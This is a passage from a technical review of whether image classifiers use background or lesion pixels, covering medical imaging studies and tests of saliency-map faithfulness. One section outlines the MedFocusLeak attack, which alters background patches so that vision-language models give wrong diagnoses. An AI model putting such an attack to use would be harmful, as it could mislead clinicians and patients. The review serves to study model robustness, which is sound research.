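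This fits the third view, but it doesn't show that the networks give the background the right weight. The benchmark has no grey backgrounds, so it can't separate the effect of removing a helpful background from the effect of adding a misleading one. The objects are also rectangular crops, so each includes a little of its original background.

A harder version looks more like overreliance. Fatima and colleagues took backgrounds from classes that the network easily recognises without the object, such as volleyball and canoe, and put mostly dogs in front of them. ConvNeXt-Base's accuracy fell from 83.2% to 45.4% even when the object filled a quarter of the image. It is hard to argue that the background should outweigh a dog that is so plainly visible. Some of these errors may be more reasonable than they look, though, because the inpainted scenes still contained cues to their old labels. For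 example, "volleyball" is a fair description of a scene in which a dog stands on a volleyball court, even though it is a poor label for the dog.

### Vision-language encoders

Recent encoders, the networks that turn an image into a list of numbers called an embedding, still depend on backgrounds. One comparison tested three encoders with the same architecture and data, including *LeVLJEPA*, the new image-and-text model mentioned earlier. Each had a simple classifier on top, trained on ordinary ImageNet-9 photographs. The BG-Gap was 12.1 points for CLIP's training method, 11.1 for SigLIP's and 11.3 for LeVLJEPA's. These gaps are only a little smaller than the 13 to 22 points of the networks that Xiao and colleagues trained on the same nine classes in 2020. The LeVLJEPA paper describes its own model as the least sensitive to the background, because it lost the least accuracy between the originals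 and Mixed-Rand (17.2 points, against 18.1 for SigLIP). But that drop includes the damage from cutting and pasting, and SigLIP has a slightly smaller BG-Gap.

*Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) reports that transformers with advanced pre-training, such as DINOv2, had larger gaps than standard convolutional networks. The paper's own model, which masks out the background, had the smallest gap, at 2.4 points.

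Vision-language encoders seem to represent an image roughly as the sum of its object and its background, which may explain why classifiers can easily use the background. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, pasted random objects onto random scenes and compared each composite's embedding with the sum of the embeddings of its two parts. Across 300,000 composites, the average cosine similarity (1 means the same direction) was 0.91 for SigLIP 2 and 0.82 for CLIP, compared with 0.72 for a transformer trained on ImageNet labels. These encoders give all natural images embeddings with rather similar directions, so some of this similarity might appear even if each composite were compared with the wrong object and scene.

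If the object and background parts of an embedding add up, it should be possible to remove one. Zaazou and Thomas trained encoders to give an object the same embedding whatever is behind it. They then fitted a classifier on a version of Waterbirds in which every waterbird was on water and every landbird was on land. CLIP's accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background rose from 24.5% to 91.8%. The encoder becomes worse at recognising backgrounds, which Zaazou and Thomas accept deliberately. Their encoder would suit identifying birds in any setting, but would be a poor choice for sorting photographs by habitat.

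### When the correlation breaks

The factor of 19 in the probability argument describes one collection of photographs and may not hold elsewhere. Suppose that every bird is so distant and blurry that its pixels indicate the right class only 75% of the time. The background indicates the right class 95% of the time in the training data, so the best policy on that data is to follow the background whenever the two disagree, which is right 95% of the time. If the classifier moves to a place where birds and backgrounds pair up at random, this policy is right only 50% of the time, while following the bird is still right 75% of the time. Following the background is better than following the bird only if the pairing holds for more than 75% of birds in the new place.

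Singla and colleagues also warn, about their own matchstick example, that accuracy can fall dramatically in a new domain where the correlation no longer holds. The pneumonia classifier from the first section had such a cue, since knowing the hospital helped in the pooled data but was useless in Indiana. A predictive cue is therefore not necessarily legitimate. A flame is a safer cue because matches burn in much the same way everywhere.

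Relying on a correlation can also be undesirable even when the correlation holds. Suppose researchers are surveying whether waterbirds are moving inland. A classifier that uses water as evidence might classify 95% of the birds correctly but misclassify the waterbirds that have moved inland, which the survey is meant to find.

Before calling background use a fault, a tester must specify what the label means, which cues may count towards it, where people will use the classifier, and how often the object will appear with its usual surroundings there. The tester needs these details to decide what to change in the image. For a bird classifier on a camera fixed above a lake, where fog may hide the water, the relevant test is to obscure the water, and a failure when the water is replaced with forest hardly matters. That same failure is a serious fault in a phone app that has to name birds anywhere,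 so replacing the background is the right test for the app.

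## Whether medical classifiers depend on the lesion

The relevant pixels should be easier to identify in medical images, because the label names a disease and an expert can often outline the diseased area. A classifier that detects melanoma by the ruler next to the mole is plainly using the wrong pixels, and the pneumonia and COVID-19 classifiers from the first section had similar problems. Other researchers have tested more directly whether a diagnosis depends on the diseased tissue, mostly by covering, filling or editing parts of the image. Almost nobody has confined an adversarial attack to the pixels outside the lesion.

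### Skin images without the lesion

In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) removed the lesion from magnified photographs of skin in three steps. They blacked out the lesion but left its silhouette, then covered the silhouette with a black box, and finally enlarged the box to at least 250 by 250 pixels, or about 70% of the 299 by 299 image. They trained and tested a separate Inception-v4 network on each version, using 2,594 images from the ISIC Archive, a large public collection, and 872 from a teaching atlas.

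Performance fell with each step but stayed well above chance. The AUC was 0.88 with full images and 0.74 with the largest boxes, according to a later study that quotes the results. Entirely black images gave 0.50, the chance level. Networks trained on ISIC images and tested on the atlas followed the same pattern, so the two collections may share a bias. Bissoto and colleagues call the result shocking because 157 German dermatologists had averaged only 0.67 on a published benchmark. But the dermatologists saw a different set of 100 images, so the comparison is rough.

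The experiment didn't identify the usable cues, which might include dark corners, ink, gel bubbles and ruler marks. The box itself may be another cue. It grew beyond 250 pixels when a lesion didn't fit, so its size still showed which lesions were very large, and melanomas are usually larger than harmless moles.

A network trained with the lesion hidden can learn only from the rest of the image. The experiment therefore shows that the surroundings contain information about the diagnosis, but it doesn't show that a network trained on whole images uses that information.

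Two other results from the same work are more worrying. Removing the lesion hardly changed performance on the atlas cases that are hardest to diagnose, so even the networks given the lesion seem to have gained little from it. Bissoto and colleagues also gave networks maps of five patterns that dermatologists look for inside a lesion. Networks given only these maps did worse than networks given only healthy skin, and adding the maps to the full image didn't help. The maps were not very detailed, which may partly explain these results. *Improving Lesion Detection by exploring bias on Skin Lesion dataset* (2020) extended the experiment with masks that preserve the lesion's shape, and found no gain in accuracy over images without clinically meaningful information.

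### Lesions without the surrounding skin

Nunnari, Ezema and Sonntag, of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), covered the skin instead. In *Crop it, but not too much*, they trained VGG16 networks to tell melanomas from nevi (ordinary moles) under nine conditions. The table shows their results on 7,818 ISIC images, averaged over ten data splits. Sensitivity is the share of melanomas the network identified, and specificity is the share of moles it correctly classified as harmless.

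| What the network saw | Specificity | Sensitivity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | 92.6% | 75.2% | 0.944 |
| Outer 30% of the image removed | 92.0% | 76.8% | 0.940 |
| Central circle only | 93.3% | 73.8% | 0.944 |
| Lesion only, rest black | 90.5% | 76.2% | 0.936 |
| Lesion and a narrow margin, rest black | 90.5% | 76.4% | 0.935 |
| Cropped to the lesion, skin visible | 94.7% | 80.1% | 0.961 |
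| Cropped to the lesion, skin blacked out | 84.5% | 75.7% | 0.915 |
| Cropped with a margin, skin visible | 94.8% | 77.0% | 0.958 |
| Cropped with a margin, rest black | 91.1% | 72.9% | 0.921 |

Removing the border made no significant difference, even though Bissoto and colleagues had found that the border alone predicts the diagnosis. Both results can hold, because a network can do reasonably well with either the lesion or the border if both carry information. Nunnari and colleagues trained new networks for each condition, so their results don't establish their inference that a network concentrates on the lesion when it is visible. The network trained on full images might have used the border, while another learned to classify without it.

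The border result is also unstable. In an earlier version of the study, *The effects of masking in melanoma image classification with CNNs*, accuracy fell from 90.9% to 88.2% with the same share of the border removed from the same images. The networks trained on full images took about 90 passes through the data to reach their best accuracy, and those trained on images without the border took about 42, so differences in training may account for some of the drop.

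Blacking out the skin had a clearer effect, which is easiest to see in the tightly cropped images. Specificity on these fell from 94.7% with the skin visible to 84.5% with it blacked out, so the network mistook about three times as many moles for melanomas. *The Effects of Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2020) also found that removing all the background significantly degraded classification.

The DFKI experiments can't distinguish between two explanations. One is that background can be legitimate evidence, which masking removes. Earlier work cited in *The Effects of Skin Lesion Segmentation* found that a lesion's colour relative to the surrounding skin is an important feature, and a black background makes that comparison impossible. The other is that the automatic outlines were imprecise and cut off part of the lesion's edge, which doctors also use for diagnosis.

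Nunnari and colleagues also measured how much Grad-CAM maps overlapped the lesion and the skin, using the Jaccard index (the shared area divided by the combined area). In tightly cropped images with visible skin, maps for melanomas scored 0.40 for the lesion and 0.10 for the skin, while maps for moles scored 0.20 for the lesion and 0.40 for the skin. They suggest that a network needs an "area of alternative attention" to justify calling a lesion harmless. The network may simply be classifying moles by the absence of melanoma signs, which has no particular location for a map to highlight.

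### Lesion focus and melanoma accuracy

In *The Impact of Lesion Focus on the Performance of AI-Based Melanoma Classification*, Donde (2026) tested whether training on isolated lesions makes a classifier more accurate, as it should if attending to the lesion helps. The experiments used Inception-v3 and 25,331 ISIC images. The main measure was the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of melanoma diagnoses that are right) and recall (another name for sensitivity). Ordinary training gave an F1 of 0.743. Training first on masked images, which show the lesion against a white background, and then on ordinary images gave 0.734. The highest F1, 0.780, came from taking the ordinarily trained network and training it further on a mixture of 75% ordinary and 25% masked images.

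Donde concludes that more focus on the lesion goes with better diagnosis, but the evidence for this is thin. Of the six combinations of mixture and starting point tested, only one beat ordinary training, by 0.037. The other five scored between 0.588 and 0.734. Continuing with 90% ordinary images gave only 0.663, and it is hard to see why slightly less masking would turn a gain into a loss. Scores from ordinary training also varied, with the same architecture reaching 0.718 in an earlier round. Some of the 0.037 gain may therefore be due to luck or extra training.

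The measure of focus is weaker still. One person judged whether the heat maps for 40 images were on the lesion. They judged 17 of the ordinary network's Grad-CAM maps to be misaligned, compared with 11 from RISE, which hides random parts of the image, and 4 from Sobol', which also perturbs regions and measures how much each one matters. The share of maps on the lesion therefore ranges from about half to nearly all, depending on the method. In the best network, recall rose from 68.7% to 71.9%, but the number of misaligned melanoma maps also rose, from 9 to 10 with Grad-CAM and from 1 to 3 with RISE.

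### Filling in the cancer on a mammogram

The mammography audit by Jaheen is a better test of reliance because it alters the lesion without changing the trained classifier. It covers 1,345 views (images of one breast from above or from the side) of breasts with cancer from 751 patients. Training three network designs on five splits of the data each produced 15 classifiers, and each view was tested only on classifiers trained without that patient's images.

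The audit tested whether classifiers and their saliency maps work as well in dense breasts as in non-dense ones. Dense tissue looks white on a mammogram, as many cancers do, so it can hide them. The audit included 632 views of dense breasts and 713 of non-dense breasts. The classifiers performed worse in dense breasts, with an average AUC of 0.755 compared with 0.820 in non-dense breasts when benign cases are included.

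Lesion-specific reliance (LSR) is the drop in the malignancy score when the tester fills the lesion from nearby tissue, minus the mean drop for regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast:

$$\mathrm{LSR} = \Delta(D) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Delta(R_k), \qquad \Delta(R) = \frac{z(x) - z(x_R)}{T}$$

Here $D$ is the lesion with a 5-millimetre margin, $R_1$ to $R_K$ are up to five control regions, and $x_R$ is the image with region $R$ filled in. The logit for cancer is $z$, and the constant $T$ calibrates it.

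The control regions matter because filling in tissue can lower the score even where there is no cancer. The fill may be too smooth, for instance, or a larger lesion may require a larger edit. If filling the lesion lowers the score by 1.0 in each of two breasts, but filling the control regions lowers it by an average of 0.2 in the first and 0.7 in the second, LSR is 0.8 for the first and 0.3 for the second. Without the controls, the classifier would seem to rely on both lesions equally.

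LSR was 0.34 logits lower in dense breasts than in other breasts (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.52). This means that the effect of removing the lesion rather than ordinary tissue on the predicted odds of cancer was smaller by a factor of about 1.4. Some of this gap comes from differences in the type of cancer, since 58.7% of cancers in dense breasts were calcifications (clusters of tiny calcium specks), compared with 31.8% in other breasts. After Jaheen adjusted for lesion type, lesion size, breast size and similar factors, the gap was 0.24 logits (0.02 to 0.46). That analysis was exploratory, and its interval only just excludes zero.

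Lower reliance on the lesion doesn't necessarily mean the classifiers used the wrong features. If a classifier misses a hidden cancer and gives the image a low score, erasing the cancer can't lower the score much further. And if the cancer is hard to see, the probability argument from the previous section implies that even a perfect classifier should give more weight to the surrounding tissue. The adjustment doesn't account for how visible the cancer was. A gap between groups also doesn't show how strongly the classifiers relied on lesions overall.

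The audit compared the saliency maps with radiologists' outlines of the lesions in two ways. A map scored a hit if its peak fell within 5 millimetres of the lesion. Its "energy lift" was the ratio of saliency per pixel in the lesion to saliency per pixel in the rest of the breast, measured in bits, so each additional bit doubles the ratio. The table shows the score in dense breasts minus the score in other breasts.

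| Measure | Before adjustment | After adjustment for case mix |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, hits per 100 cancers | −14.1 | −7.6 |
| Integrated Gradients, hits per 100 cancers | −10.4 | −3.7 |
| Occlusion, hits per 100 cancers | −12.7 | −6.8 |
| Grad-CAM, energy lift in bits | −0.86 | −0.15 |
| Integrated Gradients, energy lift in bits | −0.62 | +0.10 |
| Occlusion, energy lift in bits | −1.27 | −0.56 |
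| LSR, in logits | −0.34 | −0.24 |

Case mix explains much of the difference between the maps. The adjusted gap in energy lift was significant only for occlusion, and most of it came from one design, EfficientNet. That result also assumed that case mix affects all three kinds of map equally, and when Jaheen dropped the assumption, no gap in energy lift was significant. Part of the unadjusted gap must come from the images, since a simple filter that marks conspicuous spots without using a classifier also scored 0.44 bits lower in dense breasts. What the networks learned also seems to contribute, because the gap disappeared when Jaheen replaced the learned weights with random ones.

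To test the faithfulness of saliency maps, Jaheen replaced between 1% and 20% of the breast's pixels with values interpolated from their neighbours, starting with either the most or the least salient. In 94% to 99% of views, the malignancy score fell further when the most salient pixels were replaced first. The unadjusted results for Grad-CAM and occlusion were worse in dense breasts, but no difference was significant after adjustment.

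The maps therefore usually ranked the pixels in a useful order, although only about half of the Grad-CAM peaks fell on or near the cancer. This suggests that the classifiers often used tissue outside the lesion as well. The evidence is weak, though, because a map passes this test as long as its top-ranked pixels matter more than its bottom-ranked ones.

All the images were digitised films from one collection. Every view, benign or malignant, contained a lesion that a radiologist had found, so the results may not apply to screening, where some cancers are completely hidden.

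### A planted marker in retinal photographs

When researchers plant a cue, they know where it is and how well it predicts the label. *Look at What Matters* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach with photographs of the retina, which doctors grade from 0 to 4 for damage caused by diabetes. The researchers added a marker to the training images so that it was associated with grades of 2 or more. They then tested on images from two other collections, APTOS and DDR, with this link either kept or reversed. A classifier that ignores the marker should do equally well in both cases.

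The marker was either in the black corner of the photograph, outside the field of view (the visible part of the retina), or at a fixed place within the field of view. The table shows how far quadratic weighted kappa fell when the link was reversed. Kappa measures agreement with the doctors' grades, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and this version penalises large errors more than small ones.

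| Classifier | Outside, APTOS | Outside, DDR | Inside, APTOS | Inside, DDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.192 | 0.157 | 0.179 | 0.167 |
| DECO, designed to work across hospitals | 0.210 | 0.220 | 0.231 | 0.230 |
| *Look at What Matters* | under 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.262 | 0.199 |

The ordinary classifier clearly relied on the marker. On DDR, its kappa was 0.681 without a marker, 0.800 when the marker agreed with the diagnosis and 0.633 when it disagreed. An odd white patch that merely disrupted the classifier would have lowered kappa in both cases.

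Zhang and colleagues designed a model to base its grade only on 14 "lesion prototypes", patterns that it learns to associate with disease. Disabling the seven prototypes that contributed most reduced kappa to zero on two collections, which shows that the grade depends on them. But reversing the marker inside the retina reduced this model's performance more than the ordinary model's. Even when a classifier can use only its "lesion" features, those features may respond to something other than lesions.

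The model's resistance to the corner marker came from a mask, not from learning, and the trained network would have used the marker if the mask had let it through. The model collects evidence only from places that the mask identifies as retina. The simplest version selects bright pixels, so it let in most of the white marker, and reversing the link then lowered kappa by 0.245 on APTOS and 0.333 on DDR. Keeping only the largest connected bright area excluded the marker and reduced the drop to almost zero, with no retraining.

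### Adding one disease to a chest X-ray

Another test starts with a healthy image and adds a disease other than the one being tested for. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to add a single finding, such as a hernia or a lung mass, to normal chest X-rays. They then checked whether four existing models raised their scores for five other findings. A model that recognises pneumonia by its appearance shouldn't raise its pneumonia score when a hernia is added.

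All four models gave higher scores to findings that the generator had not been prompted to add. Adding a lung mass raised the other findings' scores by 20 to 58 percentile points in Ark+, the less affected of the two large general-purpose models. In ElixrB, the other, scores for pneumonia and oedema (fluid in the lungs) rose by 58 to 75 points. Cooke and colleagues conclude that the models use one disease as a shortcut for detecting others, perhaps because sicker people tend to have several.

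A radiologist and a radiology resident judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic. For the six findings used in the tests, they found the requested disease in 89% to 99% of the images. But the generator often added more than the requested disease. An enlarged heart appeared in 92% of the images with added oedema, and in 35% to 50% of the images for each other finding, so a model that gave these images a higher score for an enlarged heart was often right. The generator can also alter the whole image in ways that people can't see, so the models might partly be reacting to synthetic images in general. An edit that adds no disease would be a useful control, much like the same-shaped regions in the mammography audit.

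Some diseases also make others more likely, so when the generator adds one disease, a rise in another's score isn't always a mistake. For example, heart failure can cause both an enlarged heart and oedema. A rise in the hernia score after the generator adds oedema is much harder to justify.

Cooke and colleagues then trained a model on both real and edited images. It was much less affected by unrelated findings. On new images from the hospital system that supplied its real training images, its AUC was 0.03 to 0.19 higher than that of a similar model trained only on real images. But because each edit added only one finding, when one finding was present, the model tended to underestimate others.

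### Attacks outside the lesion

The closest example of a masked attack on medical images is MedFocusLeak, which Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) present in *When Background Matters*. It targets vision-language models, which write a diagnosis in words, rather than dedicated lesion classifiers. The attack automatically outlines the diagnostic region, then changes only the ten largest square patches that fit in the background, by up to 16/255 per pixel value. The attacker does not need the target model's weights, because the changes are optimised on four versions of CLIP and expected to transfer to the target.

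The attack often produced a wrong but plausible diagnosis. In one case, a model described a brain scan showing a possible tumour as completely normal. In a separate test on 100 chest X-rays, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against BioMedLLaMA-Vision, a medical model.

This is poor evidence that the models normally rely on the background. The attack makes the background patches resemble, to CLIP, an image of the wrong diagnosis written as text, so it adds a misleading cue rather than reversing one that was already there. It also includes a term that draws the model's attention from the lesion to the altered patches. Without that term, the attack's success score, assigned by a language model, fell from 0.74 to 0.55 for Qwen2.5-VL and from 0.46 to 0.27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ghosh and colleagues explain that altering the background isn't enough when a model keeps basing its answer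 on the lesion. If so, the models depend on the lesion to some extent, and the attack works partly by drawing their attention away from it.

Attacks on the whole image are more common than masked attacks, but they can't show which region caused the error. *CAMEO* (2026), which trains skin classifiers on lesions with swapped skin-tone backgrounds, reports that a single gradient step reduced an ordinary classifier's accuracy from 84.8% to 8.5%. The paper considers this consistent with reliance on fine background detail, but the attack changes the lesion too. Medical images may also be easy to attack for other reasons. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack* (2021) cites a finding that they are more vulnerable than natural images. So far, the evidence about lesions comes from fills, planted markers and edits, not from masked attacks.

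### Lesions that are hard to outline

Many lesions are tiny. In the DDR collection, the median outline of a microaneurysm (a small bulge in a blood vessel, and an early sign of diabetic damage) covers 12 pixels in a photograph 1,280 pixels wide. Shrinking the photograph to 224 pixels wide, a common input size, reduces the lesion to less than half a pixel, too small to protect with a mask. In the mammography audit, the median lesion covered 1.3% of the breast. An attack on the rest of the breast would reach about 76 times as many pixels as an attack on the lesion, so comparing the two would be almost meaningless without an area-matched control.

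Experts also draw outlines differently. The median microaneurysm outline covers 78 pixels in a third retinal collection, FGADR, more than six times the figure for DDR. When Zhang and colleagues enlarged the outlines in DDR by 12 pixels and kept the heat maps the same, their model's localisation score for microaneurysms fell from 0.852 to 0.641, while the score for broad, blurry Grad-CAM maps hardly changed (0.840 to 0.826). The result of a perturbation test also depends on how tightly the mask fits, as with the enlarged masks in Salient ImageNet-1M.

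For some diagnoses, the surrounding tissue is part of the evidence, even when the protected region is outlined perfectly. Doctors usually judge whether a heart is enlarged by comparing its width with that of the chest. A tester who protects the heart and replaces everything else removes the chest's width from the image, so a wrong answer wouldn't show that the classifier used a shortcut.

Other diseases, and some shortcuts, are spread over most of the image. Networks can tell a patient's sex from a brain scan, although doctors generally can't say which features reveal it. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) look for such shortcuts without outlining anything. They divide the image into regions and use saliency maps to rank the regions by importance for three models: the one under test, one trained on data balanced by sex, and one trained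 to predict sex. The tested model may be using sex as a shortcut if its ranking is closer to the sex model's than the balanced model's ranking is. This evidence is only correlational, and it depends on the saliency maps being right. But perturbing only the pixels outside the lesion could miss the shortcut entirely, because the unperturbed pixels may also reveal the patient's sex.

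## Whether perturbing low-ranked pixels can grade saliency maps

Achara and colleagues can find a diffuse shortcut only if their saliency maps correctly show which regions matter. One way to check a map is to protect the pixels it ranks highest, change the rest, and see whether the classifier's decision holds. If the top-ranked pixels are the ones that matter, changing the others should have little effect. Testers usually run the reverse test as well, changing the top-ranked pixels, which should have a large effect.

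The test doesn't require object outlines, so it measures a saliency map's faithfulness to the network rather than the map's accuracy in locating the object. If a network relies on the sea behind a gull, a map that highlights the sea should score well.

### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test replaces an image's pixels with a fill, highest-ranked first, while the tester records the probability of the predicted class. An insertion test starts with a completely filled image and restores the original pixels in the same order. Each test's score is the area under the probability curve. A good map has a small deletion area, because the probability falls quickly, and a large insertion area, because it rises quickly.

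Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, write the insertion area as an average over all $d$ pixels:

$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\mathrm{ins}} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} P\big(x^{(i)}\big)$$

Here $x^{(i)}$ is the image with its $i$ top-ranked pixels intact and the rest filled, and $P$ is the probability of the class the network predicted for the original image. Suppose an image has only four patches. Restoring them in one map's order might give probabilities of 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, for a score of 0.80, while another map's order might give 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, for a score of 0.50.

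The insertion curve, read from right to left, shows how the classifier's output changes as pixels are removed, starting with the lowest-ranked. *Learn to Rank* (2026) also separately reports accuracy over a whole set of images when the least important regions are removed first.

The same ranking has to work for any number of pixels, so the best set of 100 pixels, for example, must be part of the best set of 101. This condition fails when two pixels matter only as a pair. Møller and colleagues admit that the condition is arguably unrealistic for many real models.

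They also trained a network to produce maps that maximise the score directly. Across four classifiers, its maps averaged 0.494 on insertion area minus deletion area, compared with 0.422 for RISE and 0.374 for Integrated Gradients. Training used the same black and blurred fills as grading, so the high score was expected and is weak evidence that the maps are right.

### Black fill and the dark dog

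The usual fills are black for deletion and a blurred copy of the image for insertion. *FRInGe* (2026) uses blur for both, averaging over a window about a tenth as wide as the image.

Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020) prove in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* that any fixed fill favours pixels far from the fill value. A pixel that already has the fill value doesn't change when the tester "removes" it, so it can't improve either score, however important it is.

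If an image shows a black dog on snow and removed pixels are filled with black, covering the dog barely changes the image, so a map that correctly ranks the dog first gets a poor deletion score. In the insertion test, restoring only the snow brings back the dog's outline, so a map that ranks the snow first scores very well. Hsieh and colleagues note that explanations optimised for such scores often leave out dark objects. Other fills have the same problem with other objects. Blurring, for example, hardly changes a region that was already out of focus.

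Some maps ignore the same pixels as the test. Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's score by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, so with a black baseline every black pixel scores zero. A map and a test that both use black can therefore agree because both ignore black pixels, even if the classifier relies on them. On MNIST with black fill, Integrated Gradients had an insertion area of 803, against 502 for a map that Hsieh and colleagues designed themselves. When only the fill was changed, to white, Integrated Gradients had 207, against 314 for their map.

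Perturbing the top-ranked pixels and perturbing the low-ranked ones can also give the same ranking opposite grades. Hsieh and colleagues compared nine rankings on ImageNet photographs, using random values as the fill. SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features, had the best deletion score and the worst insertion score, below even a random ranking. They suspect that its noisy maps pick out pixels where almost any disturbance acts like an adversarial attack.

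Møller and colleagues found a more stable ranking. They graded three kinds of saliency map on one network, using noise, black and blurred fills. The maps ranked in the same order with each fill, although the best score fell from 0.466 with black to 0.261 with blur. Three maps are too few to establish whether rankings generally stay the same across fills.

### The smallest change that flips the label

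Hsieh and colleagues propose to do without a fill. For a set of pixels $S$, they look for the smallest change confined to $S$ that alters the label:

$$\epsilon^*(S) = \min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{such that } f(x+\delta) \neq f(x) \text{ and } \delta_i = 0 \text{ for } i \notin S$$

Here $\|\delta\|_2$ is the total magnitude of the change. Let $R$ be the pixels that a map ranks highest and $\bar{R}$ the rest. A good map should have a high $\epsilon^*(\bar{R})$, because an attacker who can change only the low-ranked pixels should need a large change. It should also have a low $\epsilon^*(R)$, because a small change to the top-ranked pixels should be enough.

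These criteria depend on two assumptions, one for each region:

1. When the important pixels stay fixed, changes to the others have a weaker influence on the prediction.
2. When only the important pixels may change, even small changes easily alter the prediction.

A ranking doesn't set a cutoff between important and unimportant pixels, so Hsieh and colleagues repeat the measurement with the top 5%, 10% and so on up to 45% of the pixels as $R$. They plot $\epsilon^*$ against the size of $R$ and use the area under the curve as the map's score.

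Finding the exact minimum is intractable for modern networks. Hsieh and colleagues use masked PGD with 100 steps and search for the smallest perturbation size at which it succeeds. This gives only an upper bound, since a successful change of size 2 doesn't rule out one of size 1.5. Verification methods can give a lower bound, but they are slow and the bound is often loose.

The upper bound is a particular problem for the low-ranked pixels. A higher value there means a better grade, so a map's grade goes up if PGD happens to work badly on them. In the invented gull picture, where PGD does not change the water, a map that highlights only the bill would look perfect.

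The table shows scores for a pretrained ResNet, averaged over 100 ImageNet photographs.

| Ranking | Attack on low-ranked pixels (higher is better) | Attack on top-ranked pixels (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Method of Hsieh and colleagues | 31.62 | 43.97 |
| Input gradient | 27.13 | 45.53 |
| Integrated Gradients | 26.01 | 46.28 |
| Leave-one-out (a form of occlusion) | 22.29 | 58.46 |
| SHAP | 18.25 | 60.02 |
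| Random | 17.98 | 56.11 |

The method in the first row scores best because it optimises the criteria used for scoring. It builds the highlighted region by adding, at each step, the pixels that seem likely to improve the score most, and takes over two minutes per image. The input gradient takes a fortieth of a second and came second on both criteria. SHAP scored barely better than a random ranking on the low-ranked pixels and worse than it on the top-ranked ones.

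### Do the two assumptions hold?

Hsieh and colleagues conjecture that the input gradient does well because it needs no reference value. There is a simpler explanation, which is that the map and the test measure nearly the same thing. For a linear classifier with margin $M$ and weights $w_i$, the smallest change that flips the label is

$$\epsilon^*(S) = \frac{M}{\sqrt{\sum_{i \in S} w_i^2}}$$

A map must rank the pixels with the largest weights highest to make this as large as possible for the low-ranked pixels. The input-gradient map does this because a linear model's gradient is its weights. Much of this should also hold for deep networks.

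As with other masked attacks, an attacker can exploit pixels that contributed nothing to the decision. Suppose we double the background weights of the earlier linear classifier, whose margin came entirely from the object. The scenery's contributions still cancel out. If a map correctly highlights the object, the smallest successful change to the low-ranked pixels is 4.5. If it highlights an equally large piece of scenery instead, the smallest change is 5.2, which counts as better because larger is better for low-ranked pixels. For top-ranked pixels, where smaller is better, the correct map scores 15.5 and the wrong map 7.7. The wrong map therefore scores better on both criteria.

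Both assumptions are nearly true by definition if "important" means that the network's output is sensitive to small changes in the pixels, but they can fail if it means that the pixels contributed to the decision. A high score is still useful to someone who wants to know where a network is easiest to attack.

*CAMERAS* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2021) offers some support for the second assumption, using a saliency map that isn't computed from pixel gradients. The map combines the feature maps and gradients of a network's last convolutional layer at several image sizes. When Jalwana and colleagues focused PGD on the regions the map highlighted, the attack needed a much smaller change. But the smallest change that works within a region can't be smaller than the smallest that works on the whole image, so part of the reduction must come from stopping PGD from changing pixels unnecessarily.

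Hsieh and colleagues also argue that a map with good scores should do well on insertion and deletion, because an attack is the worst case of any perturbation. This holds only for perturbations no larger than the attack, and filling half an image changes it far more than the smallest successful attack does. On ImageNet, with a fill value of zero, Integrated Gradients had a larger insertion area than their own method (215 against 183).

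### Breast MRI

The choice of fill determined whether saliency maps looked better than chance in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (September 2026). Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen trained a transformer to classify breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant, and ran deletion tests on 116 scans. They compared three fixed fills with attention masking, which makes the transformer ignore a patch instead of filling it. The table shows deletion areas, where lower is better.

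| Ranking | Black | White | Darkest value in the scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

(The last three are relatives of Grad-CAM or combine gradients with the transformer's attention weights.)

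With black fill, all the maps scored between 0.346 and 0.358, and the random ranking scored 0.355. With attention masking, the best maps scored 0.336 and the random ranking 0.512. The best maps' scores hardly changed between the two methods, but the random ranking scored much lower with black fill because black patches reduced the model's confidence wherever they landed. Pure guessing among three classes gives a confidence of 0.33, so the black-fill scores had little room to fall further. The black fill was also darker than anything in the test scans, which must have made the patches especially unfamiliar.

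Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of the methods depends strongly on the fill. Their deletion results don't fully support this, since Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout took the top two places with every fill and the gaps between them were within the margin of error. The fill had a much clearer effect on how far the maps' scores were from chance.

With attention masking, they also ran the insertion test, in which the low-ranked patches stay hidden longest. The random ranking scored 0.505 and Grad-CAM scored 0.637. Grad-SAM, at 0.525, and two versions of another method, GMAR, were too close to random to count as better. Those three had clearly beaten random on deletion, so hiding low-ranked patches distinguished fewer maps from random than hiding top-ranked ones did.

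The study covers one task and one model, which was right on only 57% of the scans. Attention masking also requires a transformer, so it doesn't work with convolutional networks.

### Retraining after removal

For other networks, one remedy is to train on images that contain the fill. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) does this with ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". In every training and test image, ROAR replaces the map's top-ranked pixels with the average colour. It then trains a new network from scratch on the altered images and measures its accuracy. A larger drop in accuracy indicates a better map.

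Their results with random removal show why retraining seemed necessary. A ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.68% to 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of each image's pixels. A new network trained on images altered this way scored 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore still contained most of the information needed, and most of the first network's failure came from the unfamiliar fill.

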